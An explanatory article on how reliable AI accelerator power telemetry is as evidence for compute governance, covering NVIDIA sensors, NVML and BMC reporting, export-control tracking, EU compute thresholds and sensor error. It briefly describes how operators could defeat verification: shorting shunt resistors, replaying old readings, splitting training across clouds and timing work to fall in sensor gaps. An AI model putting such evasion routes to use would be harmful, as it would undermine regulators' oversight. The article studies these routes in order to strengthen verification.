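# How reliable is power telemetry from AI accelerators as evidence for hardware-based governance?

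## What is accelerator power telemetry?

Power telemetry is the stream of power, energy and usage readings that an accelerator reports about itself. An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic used in artificial intelligence, together with the board it is mounted on. The most familiar kind is the data-centre graphics processing unit, or GPU. Sensors on the board measure how much electricity the accelerator draws and how hot it runs, and counters in the chip track how busy its parts are.

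Data-centre staff collect these readings to plan cooling, set power limits and find idle machines. Researchers in AI governance have proposed also using them as evidence of how much computation a data centre ran, or of what kind. Such proposals fall under hardware-enabled governance, the use of functions in or attached to AI hardware to verify or enforce rules on AI. The operator runs the hardware and declares what it did, and the verifier, who might be a regulator or a treaty inspector, checks the declaration. Much of the difficulty arises because an operator with something to hide has a reason to falsify the readings, unlike an engineer who uses them to plan maintenance.

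NVIDIA's products are the natural example of how the readings work because of the company's large share of the data-centre GPU market. *Part-Time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023), a study of the built-in power sensors on more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs, put that share at 91.4 per cent at the time. AMD, Google and Huawei accelerators have their own interfaces, so a definition that holds for an NVIDIA reading may not apply to theirs.

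### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy. Its unit is the watt, and one watt is one joule per second. Energy is power summed over time:

E = ∫ P(t) dt

A log contains separate readings rather than a continuous curve, so in practice anyone who wants the energy multiplies each power reading by the time until the next one and adds up the results:

E ≈ P₁Δt + P₂Δt + … + PₙΔt

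This approximation is accurate only to the extent that each reading represents the power over its whole interval. If power fluctuates between readings, the total can be wrong even when every reading is correct.

An NVIDIA H100 can draw up to 700 watts. Running at that level for an hour uses 0.7 kilowatt-hours of energy, the same as running at 350 watts for two hours. A verifier can calculate total energy from a detailed power record, but can't reconstruct the record from the total. Both are useful for governance. Total energy helps indicate how much computation took place, because arithmetic uses energy. The power record helps indicate what kind of computation it was, because different programs draw power in different patterns over time.

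Electricity reaches a GPU by more than one route. Some GPUs are on cards that plug into a server's PCIe slot, PCIe being the standard link between a server's main processor and its add-in boards. These cards get most of their power at 12 volts through cables from the power supply. Yang and colleagues note that most data-centre cards use an eight-pin connector rated at 384 watts. The slot can supply another 75 watts, 10 of them on a separate 3.3-volt line. Regulators on the card then convert the supply to the much lower voltage the chip runs on. Other data-centre GPUs are modules that sit side by side on a shared baseboard and draw their power from it. NVIDIA's DGX B200 server has eight of these modules.

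### From the sensor to the verifier

A power reading begins as a very small voltage. Yang and colleagues took apart an RTX 2060 Super, a consumer graphics card, and found 0.005-ohm shunt resistors between the power connector and the regulators. All the current from the connector passes through these resistors. By Ohm's law, a current of 10 amperes through a 0.005-ohm resistor produces a voltage drop of 0.05 volts, which a current-monitor chip on the back of the board measures. Dividing the drop by the known resistance gives the current, and multiplying the current by the 12-volt supply gives the power, in this case 120 watts. A small microcontroller on the same side of the board presumably collects and forwards the readings.

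The same study found resistors and monitor chips on GPUs from NVIDIA's Kepler generation onwards, but no sign of them on the older Fermi generation or on some cheaper cards. An NVIDIA patent describes another method, which estimates power from signals of how active the chip's circuits are. A reported wattage may therefore be an estimate, although modern data-centre GPUs do measure power.

Firmware is the low-level software stored on a device that runs its sensors, clocks and power limits. It also turns the raw measurements into the number that users get. It averages power over a period called the averaging window and refreshes the result at a fixed interval. Yang and colleagues measured this interval at about 20 milliseconds on NVIDIA's V100 and about 100 milliseconds on the A100. Software that polls more often than this collects the same number repeatedly.

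The power reading can leave the server from the firmware by two routes, one of which is through the operating system. The driver, the program the operating system uses to control the GPU, holds recent samples in a buffer, and other programs fetch them through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* describes NVML as a programming interface for monitoring and managing GPUs. The command-line tool nvidia-smi builds on NVML and prints the same information for people to read.

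According to NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, NVML's basic power call returns the power draw, in milliwatts, of the GPU and its associated circuitry, such as memory. On most chips since the Ampere generation of 2020, the value is a one-second average. On the A100's chip and older chips, it is what NVIDIA calls instantaneous power. A separate call returns the total energy used, in millijoules, since the driver was last reloaded. An operator who reloads the driver resets this total to zero, so a verifier who relies on it needs to know when that happened.

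"Power" can mean several things in these tools. NVIDIA defines one reading for the entire board and another for the memory alone. Data-centre products from the Hopper generation (2022) onwards also have a reading for the module, which can include an NVIDIA processor as well as the GPU. If a log labels a reading only as "power draw", a reader can't tell which of these it is.

The other route is through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that monitors and controls the server independently of the operating system. Software reaches the BMC over the network through Redfish, an industry standard for managing servers. NVIDIA's *Redfish API*, which documents the interface for the company's DGX servers, lists average power for each GPU, each main processor and the memory of a DGX H100, and a total for the whole platform. On the DGX B200, the BMC also supplies cumulative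 energy for each GPU.

Engineers call the route through the operating system in-band and the route through the management controller out-of-band. The out-of-band route is useful to a verifier because tampering with the server's operating system does not change what the controller reports. However, the controller's figure for a GPU bypasses the driver but may still come from the GPU's own sensor and firmware, so matching readings from the two routes may not be independent measurements. The operator also administers the controller. A client logs in with a username and password, and the same interface that reads power can set power limits. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* lists the management of accounts, privileges and roles among the functions on the newer DGX B300, so an operator could perhaps give a verifier a read-only account, but the operator would still control the machine.

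Monitoring software then collects the readings and writes them to the operator's log. On a single server, the nvidia-smi command can query the readings at any interval the user chooses, such as every five seconds, and save the output to a file. Each query carries a timestamp from the server's own clock, so the operator's machine supplies both the times and the power readings. Large installations use cluster software such as NVIDIA's Mission Control, whose manual lists separate measurements for the GPUs, power shelves and electrical circuits of a DGX GB200 system. A verifier could in principle compare these measurements with one another.

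The verifier might receive data like that collected for *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), which tested whether software can recognise AI training from telemetry. The study sampled nine NVML readings once a second. At that rate, a day's record for one accelerator is a table of 86,400 rows and nine columns, which contains none of the code or data of the program being run.

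Control of the path depends on who is verifying whom, and Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two cases. In the first, an AI developer rents GPUs from a cloud company and controls only their own programs. The cloud company runs the operating system and takes the readings, so it can act as the verifier of its tenant. In the second, an operator owns the hardware, controls the full software stack and answers to an outside regulator. For this harder case, the paper assumes that the operator cannot disable the polling or tamper with the values in hardware, and cannot feed invented readings into the regulator's channel. Software alone cannot guarantee either condition, and the test results don't show whether today's hardware meets them.

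### The readings that accompany power

Seven of the nine columns in that experiment describe how busy the accelerator is and how fast its parts run. The other two are power and temperature, which NVIDIA defines as follows:

| Reading | What it counts |
|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Percentage of the last sample period (between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product) in which at least one program was running on the GPU |
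| Memory utilisation | Percentage of the same period in which the GPU was reading or writing its memory |
| Memory used | Amount of the GPU's memory in use, whether or not data is moving |
| Clock frequencies | Current speed of the arithmetic units and of the memory, in megahertz (two readings) |
| Temperature | Degrees Celsius at the chip; some products also give the margin below the maximum operating temperature |
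| PCIe traffic | Rate at which data left and entered the GPU over the PCIe link in the last 20 milliseconds (two readings) |

GPU utilisation is the easiest of these to misread. It measures the share of time in which a program is running on the chip, so a program that keeps one hundredth of the arithmetic units running without pause produces a reading of 100 per cent, the same as one that keeps all of them running. Yang and colleagues loaded an RTX 3090 with a program that used 1, 20, 40, 60, 80 and then 100 per cent of its streaming multiprocessors, the blocks into which a GPU groups its arithmetic units, and recorded a clearly separate power level for each. By NVIDIA's definition, all six loads count as full utilisation while the program runs, so power adds information that the utilisation figure lacks.

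Each reading of PCIe traffic covers 20 milliseconds, so a monitor that polls once a second samples 2 per cent of the time. The reading also leaves out NVLink, the faster connection over which NVIDIA GPUs exchange data with one another, and NVIDIA cautions that on some integrated systems PCIe is not the main path between processor and GPU. Memory use can also mislead, because on systems where the operating system manages the GPU's memory, a program's share typically stays occupied after the program has ended.

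NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), a monitoring tool for whole clusters, reads finer performance counters inside the chip. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*, written for a cluster dashboard, explains three of them. "SM active" is the fraction of clock cycles in which a streaming multiprocessor has at least one group of threads at work. "Tensor active" is the fraction in which the tensor cores, the units for matrix multiplication, are busy, and "DRAM active" is the fraction in which the GPU's memory is moving data. DCGM also reports traffic over NVLink. NVIDIA describes all of these values as averages over an interval. They do not identify the program or instruction that produced them.

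Tensor activity probably comes closest to what a verifier wants, since matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in modern AI. But it counts busy cycles, while proposed rules on AI training usually set their thresholds in operations, which are single arithmetic steps. The number of operations per busy cycle depends on the chip and the number format the program uses, so a verifier always has to infer the amount of computation from telemetry.

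### Four ways the evidence can fail

Even if an operator hands over a month of power readings from a data centre that match its declaration, the verifier could be wrong for any of four reasons.

The sensor may be wrong because no resistor has exactly its nominal resistance. Yang and colleagues found errors of up to about 5 per cent of the true power on most of the cards they checked against an external meter. The firmware's averaging can also leave out part of the chip's activity. These errors can occur without bad faith, and they are a problem for honest operators as well as verifiers.

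Coverage is the share of a system's energy use, and of its chips, that the readings include, and it may be too low. A reading for a GPU board omits the server's main processors, network equipment and cooling. More seriously, a log includes only the accelerators that someone connected to it, so even perfectly accurate readings from a thousand GPUs give no information about another hundred in the next building.

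Someone could alter the reading at any stage, from the resistor to the saved file. Some hobbyists already short-circuit the shunt resistors on their own cards, so that the sensor registers less current and the card draws more power than its limit allows. They do it to break speed records, but an operator could make the same change to conceal power use. Cryptographic attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its identity and software, can protect data after the device signs it, but cannot correct a measurement that was already false.

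Finally, an accurate reading may not support the conclusion the verifier draws from it. An accelerator that draws 700 watts for an hour could be training a language model, answering users' questions or simulating the weather. It could also be doing declared work inefficiently, or doing it efficiently and using the energy saved for something undeclared. The power record would be the same in each case, so better sensors and stronger seals would not help the verifier tell them apart.

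## What would regulators and treaty inspectors use the readings to show?

Whether a power reading is good evidence depends on what the verifier wants to show. Laws and treaty proposals call for claims of very different strength, from weakest to strongest: that a chip is running, that a cluster (a group of accelerators networked to work together) was idle, that total computation stayed under a limit, that no training took place, and that no undeclared work ran. A sensor with a 50% error could still show that a chip is running, but it could not rule out undeclared work.

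The claims also differ in how hard the operator is likely to try to deceive the verifier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review that rates 20 proposed mechanisms, sorts operators into companies, well-resourced non-state groups and states. Companies would mostly try software tricks, such as altered firmware. Non-state groups could also attack some chips physically. States have laboratories that can rewire a chip, but rewiring thousands would cost too much, so Ansari worries more about a state inserting a backdoor during manufacture.

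### A chip is running

The main use for this claim is export control. The United States bars Chinese companies from buying advanced accelerators without a licence, and it wants to know whether chips sold to other countries have stayed there. If an H100's sensor reads several hundred watts, the chip is clearly in use, so the sensor's accuracy hardly matters. The verifier needs to know which chip produced the reading and where it was. The most likely deceiver is a smuggler who has already resold the chip and might replay old readings to make it look as if it were still in use.

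Congress has focused on chip location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law.

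The committee's text allows several kinds of mechanism. The blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a definition that covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, a critic of the bill who claims no legal experience, objects that an operator who can predict an audit can move chips before it happens. The bill would also accept sworn declarations from companies or location signals from the chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

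One way to obtain a location signal is for a server at a known place to send the chip a cryptographic challenge and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This method does not require power readings, and the provisions that Rehman quotes do not mention them.

NVIDIA's own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, collects power readings from the servers on which customers install it. Jacobs reported in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software sends these readings to a cloud service run by NVIDIA, along with GPU utilisation, memory bandwidth and location. Installation was optional when NVIDIA introduced the software in December 2025, and Jacobs thought it unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to install it.

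NVIDIA has since made the software compulsory for some customers. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require all neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use the software, so that US officials could audit where their chips are. The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to World Journal's Chinese-language report *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million in 2023 alone, so most of the company's chips are probably still outside the scheme.

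Power readings seem to play little part in Nvidia's location check. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, a Vietnamese summary of reporting by The Register, says the software combines power draw, temperature and network delay in one package of data and signs it with a certificate built into each chip. The certificate identifies the chip, and the delay helps to locate it. The power reading could show that the chip is under load, which is of little use to an export auditor.

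### A cluster was idle

If a rule or agreement ordered work to stop, a verifier would need to show that it had stopped. Baker and colleagues, who set out how states could check one another's compliance with AI agreements, list temporarily pausing a cluster among the possible responses to ambiguous signs of a violation. Power readings are well suited to showing that work has stopped, because busy chips draw far more power than idle ones and data centres already meter their electricity. Ansari rates power monitoring as deployable today for coarse detection.

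The tolerable error depends on the size of the cluster and the smallest activity inspectors need to detect. Suppose each chip could draw an extra 35 watts, 5 per cent of an H100's maximum, without the readings showing it. Across 10,000 chips, that is 350 kilowatts, enough to run 500 of them at full power. Training BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to a figure Ansari cites. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, so two such training runs could go undetected within the 350 kilowatts.

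Baker and colleagues would accept that, since they aim only to detect large-scale use, which they define as thousands of chips working for months. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, however, the same 35-watt error per chip would equal the power draw of 5,000 chips running at full power, which is too large an error for that purpose. Some sensor errors shrink as the reading falls, which helps when chips are idle, but a fixed offset does not. An operator ordered to stop has a strong reason to cheat and may be a state, so the verifier would probably want its own meter as well as the chips' reports.

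### Total computation stayed under a limit

Laws already use limits of this kind, and they rely on developers' own figures. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations carries systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. A lower threshold, 10²³, helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* equates this lower threshold with training a model of a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, on a large dataset.

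The guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued for general-purpose models include an annex on estimating training compute. Developers may choose between two methods, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* explains. One is to track the use of GPUs. An estimate of this type usually has the form

C = N × t × R × U

where N is the number of chips, t the running time in seconds, R each chip's peak rate in operations per second and U the fraction of that peak the program achieves. An H100's peak is about 10¹⁵ operations a second for 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. Ten thousand H100s running for 30 days at 40 per cent of peak would perform 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU threshold. At 35 per cent they would perform 9.1 × 10²⁴ and stay under it. The GPU utilisation that nvidia-smi prints can't supply U, because it could read close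 to 100 per cent in both cases.

The other method is to work out the number of operations from the model's architecture. For most language models, a common approximation is six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training data:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Neither method requires a power reading.

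Estimates must be accurate to within 30 per cent, according to both Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models* and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. If the estimate is 9 × 10²⁴, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is a range that includes the 10²⁵ threshold. To be sure that a model was under the threshold, a regulator would need an estimate no higher than 7.7 × 10²⁴. The margin is reasonable for companies that keep records of their method and are legally accountable to a regulator. A treaty partner that suspected deliberate under-reporting would want a smaller margin and a way to check the inputs.

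In the United States, Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also applied to clusters with fast networking that could exceed 10²⁰ operations a second, which is roughly 100,000 H100s at the peak rate above. The Trump administration rescinded the order in January 2025. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain, where testing is voluntary, all relied on self-reported figures and that none set up an independent technical check.

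Developers could also split a training run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a small job. Ansari cites a calculation by RAND, a US research organisation, that BLOOM's training could be divided into 58 pieces of 10²² operations each. Accurate telemetry at every company would not reveal the full run unless the companies compared their records.

Several proposals would have the chip count operations. According to Ansari, RAND pointed out in 2024 that the H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic over its links. RAND suggested adapting these counters for governance and adding logic to enforce a limit set by a licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest design for on-chip metering but the weakest against a hostile operator, because firmware can access the counters, which were designed for debugging.

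Two other designs would need new hardware. One places small security blocks across the chip, and each block shuts down part of the chip when an allowance of computation runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. The other, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors all instructions and data entering and leaving the AI chip.

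Ansari classes on-chip metering as still needing research and development because no working prototype exists, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years for the new chips to become widespread. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which is based on a workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy, similarly presents verifiable reporting of compute as something future hardware could support. It lists secure meters among the components and calls for more research into tamper resistance. A counter that a verifier could trust would make power readings largely unnecessary for this claim. Until chips have one, power offers a rough check on the U in a developer's estimate, because a chip working near its peak usually draws more power than one that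 spends most of its time waiting for data.

### No training took place

If an agreement allowed a data centre to answer users' questions but not to train new models, the verifier would need evidence about the kind of work as well as the amount. Training a large model draws high power for long stretches, but Ansari points out that climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling do too, so power alone can't distinguish them from training. As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no published study measuring how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms.

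Classifiers that combine power with network traffic and usage readings do better. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy in identifying AI training across ten types of model. Even that accuracy may not be enough if forbidden training is rare. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs a month, ten of which are forbidden training, and the classifier mislabels 5 per cent of both forbidden and permitted jobs. It would catch nine or ten of the forbidden jobs and flag about 500 permitted ones. That error rate could not justify a penalty, but an inspector could work with it if a flag led only to a request for clarification, the first step in the graduated responses that Baker and colleagues suggest.

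The rule would also need a minimum size for the training jobs it covers. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation of the original training, so a ban that included it would require far more sensitive detection. The 95 per cent figure also comes from cooperative settings. Ansari found no systematic tests against operators who disguise their training. A company breaking a domestic rule might do this, and a state breaking a treaty almost certainly would. More detailed readings might help to detect disguised training, but they could also reveal trade secrets.

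### No undeclared work ran

In Baker and colleagues' verification scheme, each operator would declare its large clusters and everything it ran on them. The verifier would then check that the operator did the declared work as described and within the rules, that the declared clusters did nothing else, and that no hidden clusters exist. Power readings would mainly help the verifier check whether the declared clusters did anything else. To find hidden clusters, the verifier would need other methods, such as infrared imaging from a distance, which might detect their heat.

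One test compares the chip-hours a cluster used with the chip-hours its declared work should have taken. Suppose an operator declares 10²⁵ operations on H100s, and the verifier assumes that competent engineers can reach 50 per cent of peak. The work should then have taken about 5.6 million chip-hours. An honest operator who reached only 40 per cent would have used 6.9 million, leaving about 1.4 million, a fifth of the total, unexplained. If the verifier allows for this gap, a dishonest operator who does reach 50 per cent can use those 1.4 million chip-hours for undeclared work.

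Baker and colleagues outline two ways power measurements could narrow the gap. The verifier could convert measured power into an estimate of operations, or compare the pattern of power over time with the pattern the declared work should produce. Either method also requires confirming that the operator did the declared work, for example by rerunning random samples of it on trusted hardware.

This claim leaves the least room for error. O'Gara and colleagues observe that leading developers typically train on more than 100,000 H100s. If a fifth of the work on a cluster that size were unexplained, it would equal the work of 20,000 chips, easily enough for the large-scale use that Baker and colleagues want to detect. To keep the unexplained part below 1,000 chips, the verifier would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the cluster's work. An operator could also combine undeclared work at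 a known site with a hidden cluster, each too small to break the rule alone. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest setting the limit for each at half the overall limit.

They also assume the most hostile operator, a state determined to hide what it is doing, so they see serious obstacles to relying on the chips' own security features and give separate sensors a large role. Ansari is more optimistic about on-chip protection and argues that, since no chip can resist every attack by a state, hardware for AI treaties should aim to ensure that tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find later. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency already depend on this standard.

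### The dispute over monitoring functions in chips

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, questioned whether chip tracking would work, calling the requirements of the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, recalled NVIDIA representatives telling him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

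NVIDIA's decision in November 2026 to require neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence makes the association's objection harder to defend but doesn't refute it, because software that works on a cooperative customer's servers may fail against a smuggler who controls the machine. Cost is a weaker objection. Ansari cites an estimate that timing-based location checks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

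NVIDIA also disputes the need for tracking. In a statement to MIT Technology Review in October 2026, it called the known diversion of controlled products insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. Tom's Hardware reported that US authorities believe billions of dollars' worth of restricted hardware has reached Chinese buyers, and in March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips on that scale. O'Gara and colleagues argue that the industry has a commercial reason to cooperate, because governments would have less reason to extend export controls to more countries if they could verify where chips are and how their owners use them.

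China objects to remote control of the chips it imports. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip the company designed for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors. It has since described Fleet Intelligence as open-source software that customers install and can inspect, and that cannot disable a GPU. Ansari expects other chip-importing countries to resist remote control too, because it would give the few chip-producing states power over everyone else's infrastructure.

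Baker and colleagues would address such fears by having both sides vet the monitoring devices and by physically limiting what the devices can transmit. Proposals that go beyond monitoring could require several governments to approve any shutdown. An importing country should find power telemetry easier to accept than an off-switch because telemetry only reports, as long as a foreign inspector's account on the management controller can't change the power limits. The Chip Security Act would not let anyone turn off a smuggled chip, but Foster says he will propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting.

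## How accurate is the built-in power sensor?

Converting the voltage across a shunt resistor into a reported wattage can introduce errors in watts and errors in time. An error in watts persists however long the load is held constant. An error in time means that the reading is correct, but for a different period from the one the user assumes. Errors in watts are the main concern for a verifier adding up a month's energy use, but one trying to recognise a program from its pattern of power use also has to consider errors in time.

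### Errors in watts

Digitising the voltage rounds it to one of a fixed number of steps, which probably adds little error. The external meter that Yang and colleagues used has the same model of current-monitor chip as many GPUs. Its converter divides 0 to 200 amperes into 4,096 steps of about 0.05 amperes each. At 12 volts, one step is 0.6 watts, less than 0.1 per cent of an H100's maximum power.

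The resistor matters more. Suppose its nominal value is 0.005 ohms but its actual resistance is 0.00525 ohms, 5 per cent higher. A current of 10 amperes then produces 0.0525 volts instead of 0.05, and firmware that divides by the nominal value calculates 126 watts instead of the true 120. At 20 amperes it calculates 252 watts instead of 240. The error in watts doubles with the load but remains 5 per cent of the true power.

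To measure such errors, Yang and colleagues connected a commercial meter between the power supply and the card. They also placed an adapter board in the PCIe slot to route the slot's 12-volt supply through the meter. The meter's own software logs ten readings a second, so they wrote a replacement that logs 5,000. The study covered more than 25 card models from 12 generations, but they could attach the meter only to the roughly 20 cards they had on hand.

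They held each card at several constant power levels and compared its readings with the meter's. For an RTX 3090 they used seven levels, from idle to full load, and repeated each eight times. The points fell almost exactly on a straight line (R² = 0.9999), which means that

reported power = a × true power + b

A perfect sensor would have a slope a of 1 and a fixed offset b of 0. On the RTX 3090 the slope was not 1, so the error grew in proportion to the load. The error was within about ±5 per cent on most cards. The offset sometimes cancelled part of the error from the slope.

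An earlier version of NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi gave the accuracy of readings as ±5 watts. In the current manual, the definitions of average and instantaneous power give no accuracy figure. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites NVIDIA documentation for an error of ±5 per cent in NVML's readings, and a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Power consumption measurement with nvidia-smi* advises users to assume the same. The two figures agree at 100 watts, but at 700 watts an error of 5 per cent is 35 watts, seven times the figure in the earlier manual.

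Researchers have often used the readings without checking them. Yang and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that five mentioned nvidia-smi or NVML without describing how they used it. When the studies gave a margin of error, it was NVIDIA's figure of 5 watts. Some recent work is more careful. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) uses board readings as its reference for true power, but compares them with power measured at the wall for two of its devices.

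The ±5 per cent figure is uncertain because the external meter has errors too. Its makers rate it to ±0.5 amperes and ±0.1 volts, so for a card drawing 400 watts at 12 volts, its reading could be off by about 9 watts, or 2.3 per cent. The meter also leaves out the slot's 3.3-volt line, which can carry up to 10 watts. If a card and the meter differ by 5 per cent, the card's true error could therefore be below 3 per cent or above 7. But an error in a single meter would shift the results for all the cards in the same direction, so it can't explain why they differed from one another.

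It is also unclear how well the figure applies to the chips that matter most for AI governance. The ten H100s in the study were PCIe cards in a university cluster and at a cloud company, and the meter apparently could not be connected to them. The 700-watt H100s in large AI clusters are modules on a shared baseboard, so a meter designed for PCIe cards would not fit them. The modules' resistors presumably have similar tolerances, but the study did not test this.

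Because the relationship is a straight line, a verifier can find a and b by comparing a card with a reliable meter once, at two or more power levels, and then correct the card's later readings. When Yang and colleagues applied this correction to their energy measurements, the remaining error fell almost to zero. They found no clear pattern by model or manufacturer, so each card would need its own correction. Uncorrected readings are still a good guide to changes in a card's own power use. Collecting more of them doesn't make the total more accurate, because a card that reads 5 per cent low today will probably read 5 per cent low all year.

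Rahman and Tajdari made a cruder check, using a smart plug that measured the power of a whole workstation once a second. They collected 13,571 pairs of readings over 49 runs. In the runs that did not put a heavy load on the CPU, power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt that NVML reported. They concluded that NVML tracks changes in GPU power accurately.

A power supply loses some electricity as heat, so the agreement is less close than it looks. If the supply was 90 per cent efficient, each extra watt at the GPU should have added 1.11 watts at the wall. A slope of 0.97 would then mean the NVML readings rose more than 10 per cent too fast, unless the plug read low or small differences in timing lowered the slope. The test rules out large errors in NVML, but it can't confirm that NVML is accurate to within 5 per cent.

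### Errors in time

On an A100, the power reading that NVIDIA calls instantaneous is an average over 25 milliseconds, updated every 100 milliseconds. Power use during the other 75 milliseconds has no effect on the readings.

Yang and colleagues discovered this with a program that switches a GPU between high and low power in a square wave. The wave repeated every 100 milliseconds, the same as the sensor's update interval. If each reading averaged the whole interval, it would cover one full cycle, so the readings would stay level, halfway between high and low. The RTX 3090's readings stayed level, but the A100's swung up and down.

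To find the length of the averaging window, the researchers simulated the readings that different windows would produce and looked for the closest match to the real readings. They repeated this 192 times for each of three cards. Because they already knew the shape of the load, they didn't need the external meter and could use the method on remote machines, including the H100s. The table gives their results for recent generations.

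| GPU | Driver or setting | New reading every | Each reading averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal and Volta generations, including the V100 | All tested | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| Turing generation | All tested | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| A100 | All tested | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| Other Ampere cards, and Ada generation | Before March 2023 | 100 ms | 1 second |
| The same cards | Release 530 | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| The same cards | Later releases, default | 100 ms | 1 second |
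| The same cards | Later releases, instant option | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| H100 | Default | 100 ms | 1 second |
| H100 | Instant option | 100 ms | 25 ms |

On many cards, the default reading changed from a one-second average to a 100-millisecond average and back within a few driver releases, while its name stayed the same. A verifier comparing logs from before and after such an update might see sharp swings in power appear or vanish and suspect that the workload had changed. A useful log would therefore record the driver version and the exact power option along with each wattage.

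Another possible problem is that the H100's default reading, which NVIDIA defines as an average for the last second, covers only a quarter of that time. Yang and colleagues describe the average reading on GPUs as a running average of the instant one. If the H100 works this way, its one-second figure combines only ten 25-millisecond windows. They also report in their summary of the study that the A100 and H100 sample power only 25 per cent of the time. NVIDIA's definition doesn't mention any gaps.

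They also tested one GH200, which combines a Hopper GPU and an NVIDIA main processor in one package. Its window was shorter still, at 20 milliseconds in every 100 for the GPU and 10 for the processor. The instant reading was consistently higher than the average one, even at idle, when the two should agree. The researchers loaded the processor and the GPU separately and found that the instant reading covered both, and presumably the memory as well, while the average reading covered only the GPU. Switching between the two readings therefore changes which hardware is measured as well as the time period.

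Gaps in the readings can cause large errors in calculated energy. Suppose an A100 alternates between 50 milliseconds at 400 watts and 50 milliseconds at 100 watts, averaging 250 watts. If the 25-millisecond window always falls in the high half of the cycle, the sensor reports 400 watts, and the calculated energy is 60 per cent too high. If it always falls in the low half, the result is 60 per cent too low. The sensor starts its cycle when the machine boots, and users can't choose where the window falls.

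In tests with a 100-millisecond load, the A100's energy error varied between trials with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of up to 30 per cent. Yang and colleagues reduced this spread to below 5 per cent by inserting 25-millisecond pauses between groups of repetitions. Each pause shifted the load by a quarter of a cycle relative to the sensor, so after four shifts the sensor's measurement windows had covered the whole cycle.

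The same problem affected ordinary programs. The researchers ran nine benchmarks, including image compression, option pricing and a language model, on an RTX 3090 and an A100. When they ran each program once and used the raw readings, the average error in measured energy was 39 per cent. They then repeated each program at least 32 times or for five seconds, added pauses where the sensor had gaps, ran four separate trials and discarded the early readings, taken while power was still rising. These changes reduced the average error to 4.9 per cent, about the same as the sensor's error in measuring power under a constant load.

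A verifier can't ask an operator to pause and repeat a training run to improve the sensor's readings. Over a long run, though, the load and the sensor will usually drift out of step without pauses. Yang and colleagues found that the A100's sensor typically updates every 101 milliseconds. A load that repeats every 100 milliseconds would shift by one millisecond relative to the sensor at each update, so the sensor's window would pass over the whole cycle in about ten seconds. For energy totals over days or weeks, gaps in the readings should therefore matter much less than the 5 per cent error in watts, unless an operator times work to fall in the gaps.

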